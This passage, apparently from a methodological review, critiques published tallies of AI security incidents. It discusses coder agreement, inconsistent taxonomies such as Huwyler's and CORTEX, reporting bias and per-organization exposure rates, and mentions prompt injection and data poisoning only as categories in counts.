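Bieringer and colleagues published no kappa for their trial on database incidents. Their taggers disagreed about harm and wider effects, which do not directly concern the root cause, so the trial gives little evidence about how consistently people identify causes. The researchers concluded that taggers need guidelines for harm, and noted that there seems to be no standard way to judge whether an incident could affect other systems.

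Language models can now do some of the coding. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used one to extract organizations' responses from news articles about incidents. A second model checked 375 extracted statements and rated 86.7 per cent as faithful to the article. Most of the others had lost a qualification or the name of whoever made the claim. In a study of causes, such an error could turn "the company believes a token leaked" into an established cause.

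### Published counts

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) classifies 133 cases that the AI Incident Database received between 30 May and 17 November 2025. Its taxonomy has nine categories of threat.

| Category | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 81 | 61% |
| Unreliable outputs | 36 | 27% |
| Supply chain | 7 | 5% |
| The other six categories | 9 | 7% |

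The "misuse" category combines attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection and jailbreaking, with deepfakes and disinformation, in which someone usually uses a working system to harm other people. The 61 per cent therefore doesn't measure the share of attacks on AI systems, and it doesn't show why any attack succeeded.

The paper also describes its sample inconsistently. The methods section gives the period as 2019 to 2025 and names unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures, but the results section gives the figures above. Huwyler does not mention a second coder, so there is no kappa either.

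Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) report a larger count in *CORTEX*, a system for scoring AI risks. They say they manually assigned each of more than 1,200 incidents to one of 29 groups of vulnerabilities. The two largest groups are toxic or misleading outputs (66 incidents) and discriminatory outcomes (57). The groups closest to security causes include prompt injection (42), poisoned training data (31), supply-chain or pretrained-model injection (15), and missing monitoring or audit trails (12).

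However, the 29 counts add up to 624, about half of the stated 1,200 incidents. The table may cover only the most frequently cited types, but the paper does not explain the difference. Prompt injection accounts for 6.7 per cent of incidents if the total is 624, or 3.5 per cent if it is 1,200.

The groups also mix attacks, weaknesses and harms, and each incident can go in only one group. An unnoticed prompt injection could go under "prompt injection" or "lack of monitoring", but not both. This distorts the totals, as does any record limited to one cause.

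Muhammad and colleagues then use the counts to score likelihood, giving the highest score to the quarter of the groups reported most often. Missing monitoring is in the bottom third. A company relying on this score could conclude that monitoring failures are unlikely, but the low count may only mean that news articles seldom mention them.

Counts limited to security are rarer. Krawczyk and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of 500 attacks on AI, in which 53.6 per cent targeted weaknesses in the model, 35.2 per cent weaknesses in the data and 11.2 per cent weaknesses in deployment. The dataset is named after MITRE's ATLAS, but MITRE's collection of case studies held only 22 entries when Bieringer and colleagues checked in June 2024, so it is doubtful that all 500 were documented attacks on systems in use. The categories also classify attacks by target, so a poisoned dataset would count as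 "data" whether it came from a compromised vendor or an unchecked web page.

*Agents of Chaos* contains a more recent security dataset of 284 attacks, with a clear method and two coders, but the attacks reflect what researchers chose to study. No public dataset from 2026 appears to combine confirmed attacks on AI systems with causes that investigators established from internal evidence.

### Why counts don't show how often each cause leads to attacks

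Most cases in general incident databases are not attacks on AI systems. The databases count cases in which a chatbot invents a legal precedent or a person makes a deepfake, even though nobody breached a system's security. Removing such cases would leave a much smaller set and could substantially change the share of each cause.

People outside the affected organization also rarely see what caused an incident. Popchanovska and colleagues collected 9,705 incident entries from three public repositories and represented each with a single news article. They note that lawsuits and public statements are more likely to reach the news, while engineering fixes, retraining and changes to monitoring usually stay in internal documents. Evidence of an over-privileged token or an ignored alert would also be in those documents. Someone classifying an incident from the article alone will tend to record the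 attack technique or the harm instead of the root cause.

Failures that are hard to notice may never enter a database. In one study of generative AI cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of all incidents. These incidents were not necessarily attacks, but the figure suggests that monitoring misses many failures. If an attack leaves no visible fault, people may not report it either.

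Attacks with some causes are also more likely to become public than others. Suppose unchecked data leads to 100 attacks in a year and compromised suppliers lead to 20. Victims notice and disclose 5 per cent of the first group, because poisoned answers look like ordinary mistakes, and 80 per cent of the second, because suppliers have to warn their customers. A database would then contain 5 attacks through unchecked data and 16 through compromised suppliers, and a reader would wrongly conclude that compromised suppliers lead to more attacks.

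Counting rules can also change the totals. Krawczyk and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents in March 2026, so counting reports would give more weight to incidents that drew more press coverage. The study of 9,705 entries did not remove duplicate entries for incidents that appeared in more than one repository. Sidhu and colleagues say there is no settled way to count one failure that harms people across many deployments. LiteLLM's October release, for example, could count as one incident or as one for every organization that installed it.

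Even a complete list of attacks would not show the risk of each cause without a count of the organizations exposed to it. Suppose 30 attacks came through retrieval stores, which 30,000 organizations used, and 10 came through adapters, which only 1,000 used. Adapters would have the higher rate, with one attack per 100 organizations compared with one per 1,000 for retrieval stores, despite accounting for fewer attacks.

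An organization can avoid some of these problems when it counts its own incidents, because it has the internal evidence and knows how many systems it runs. It should report confirmed attacks separately from other failures and show the share with unknown causes. It should also state its rule for choosing a primary cause and how closely its analysts agreed, measured by kappa. If 12 of 40 attacks have no established cause, for example, a chart of causes should include all 40 and label those 12 "unknown".
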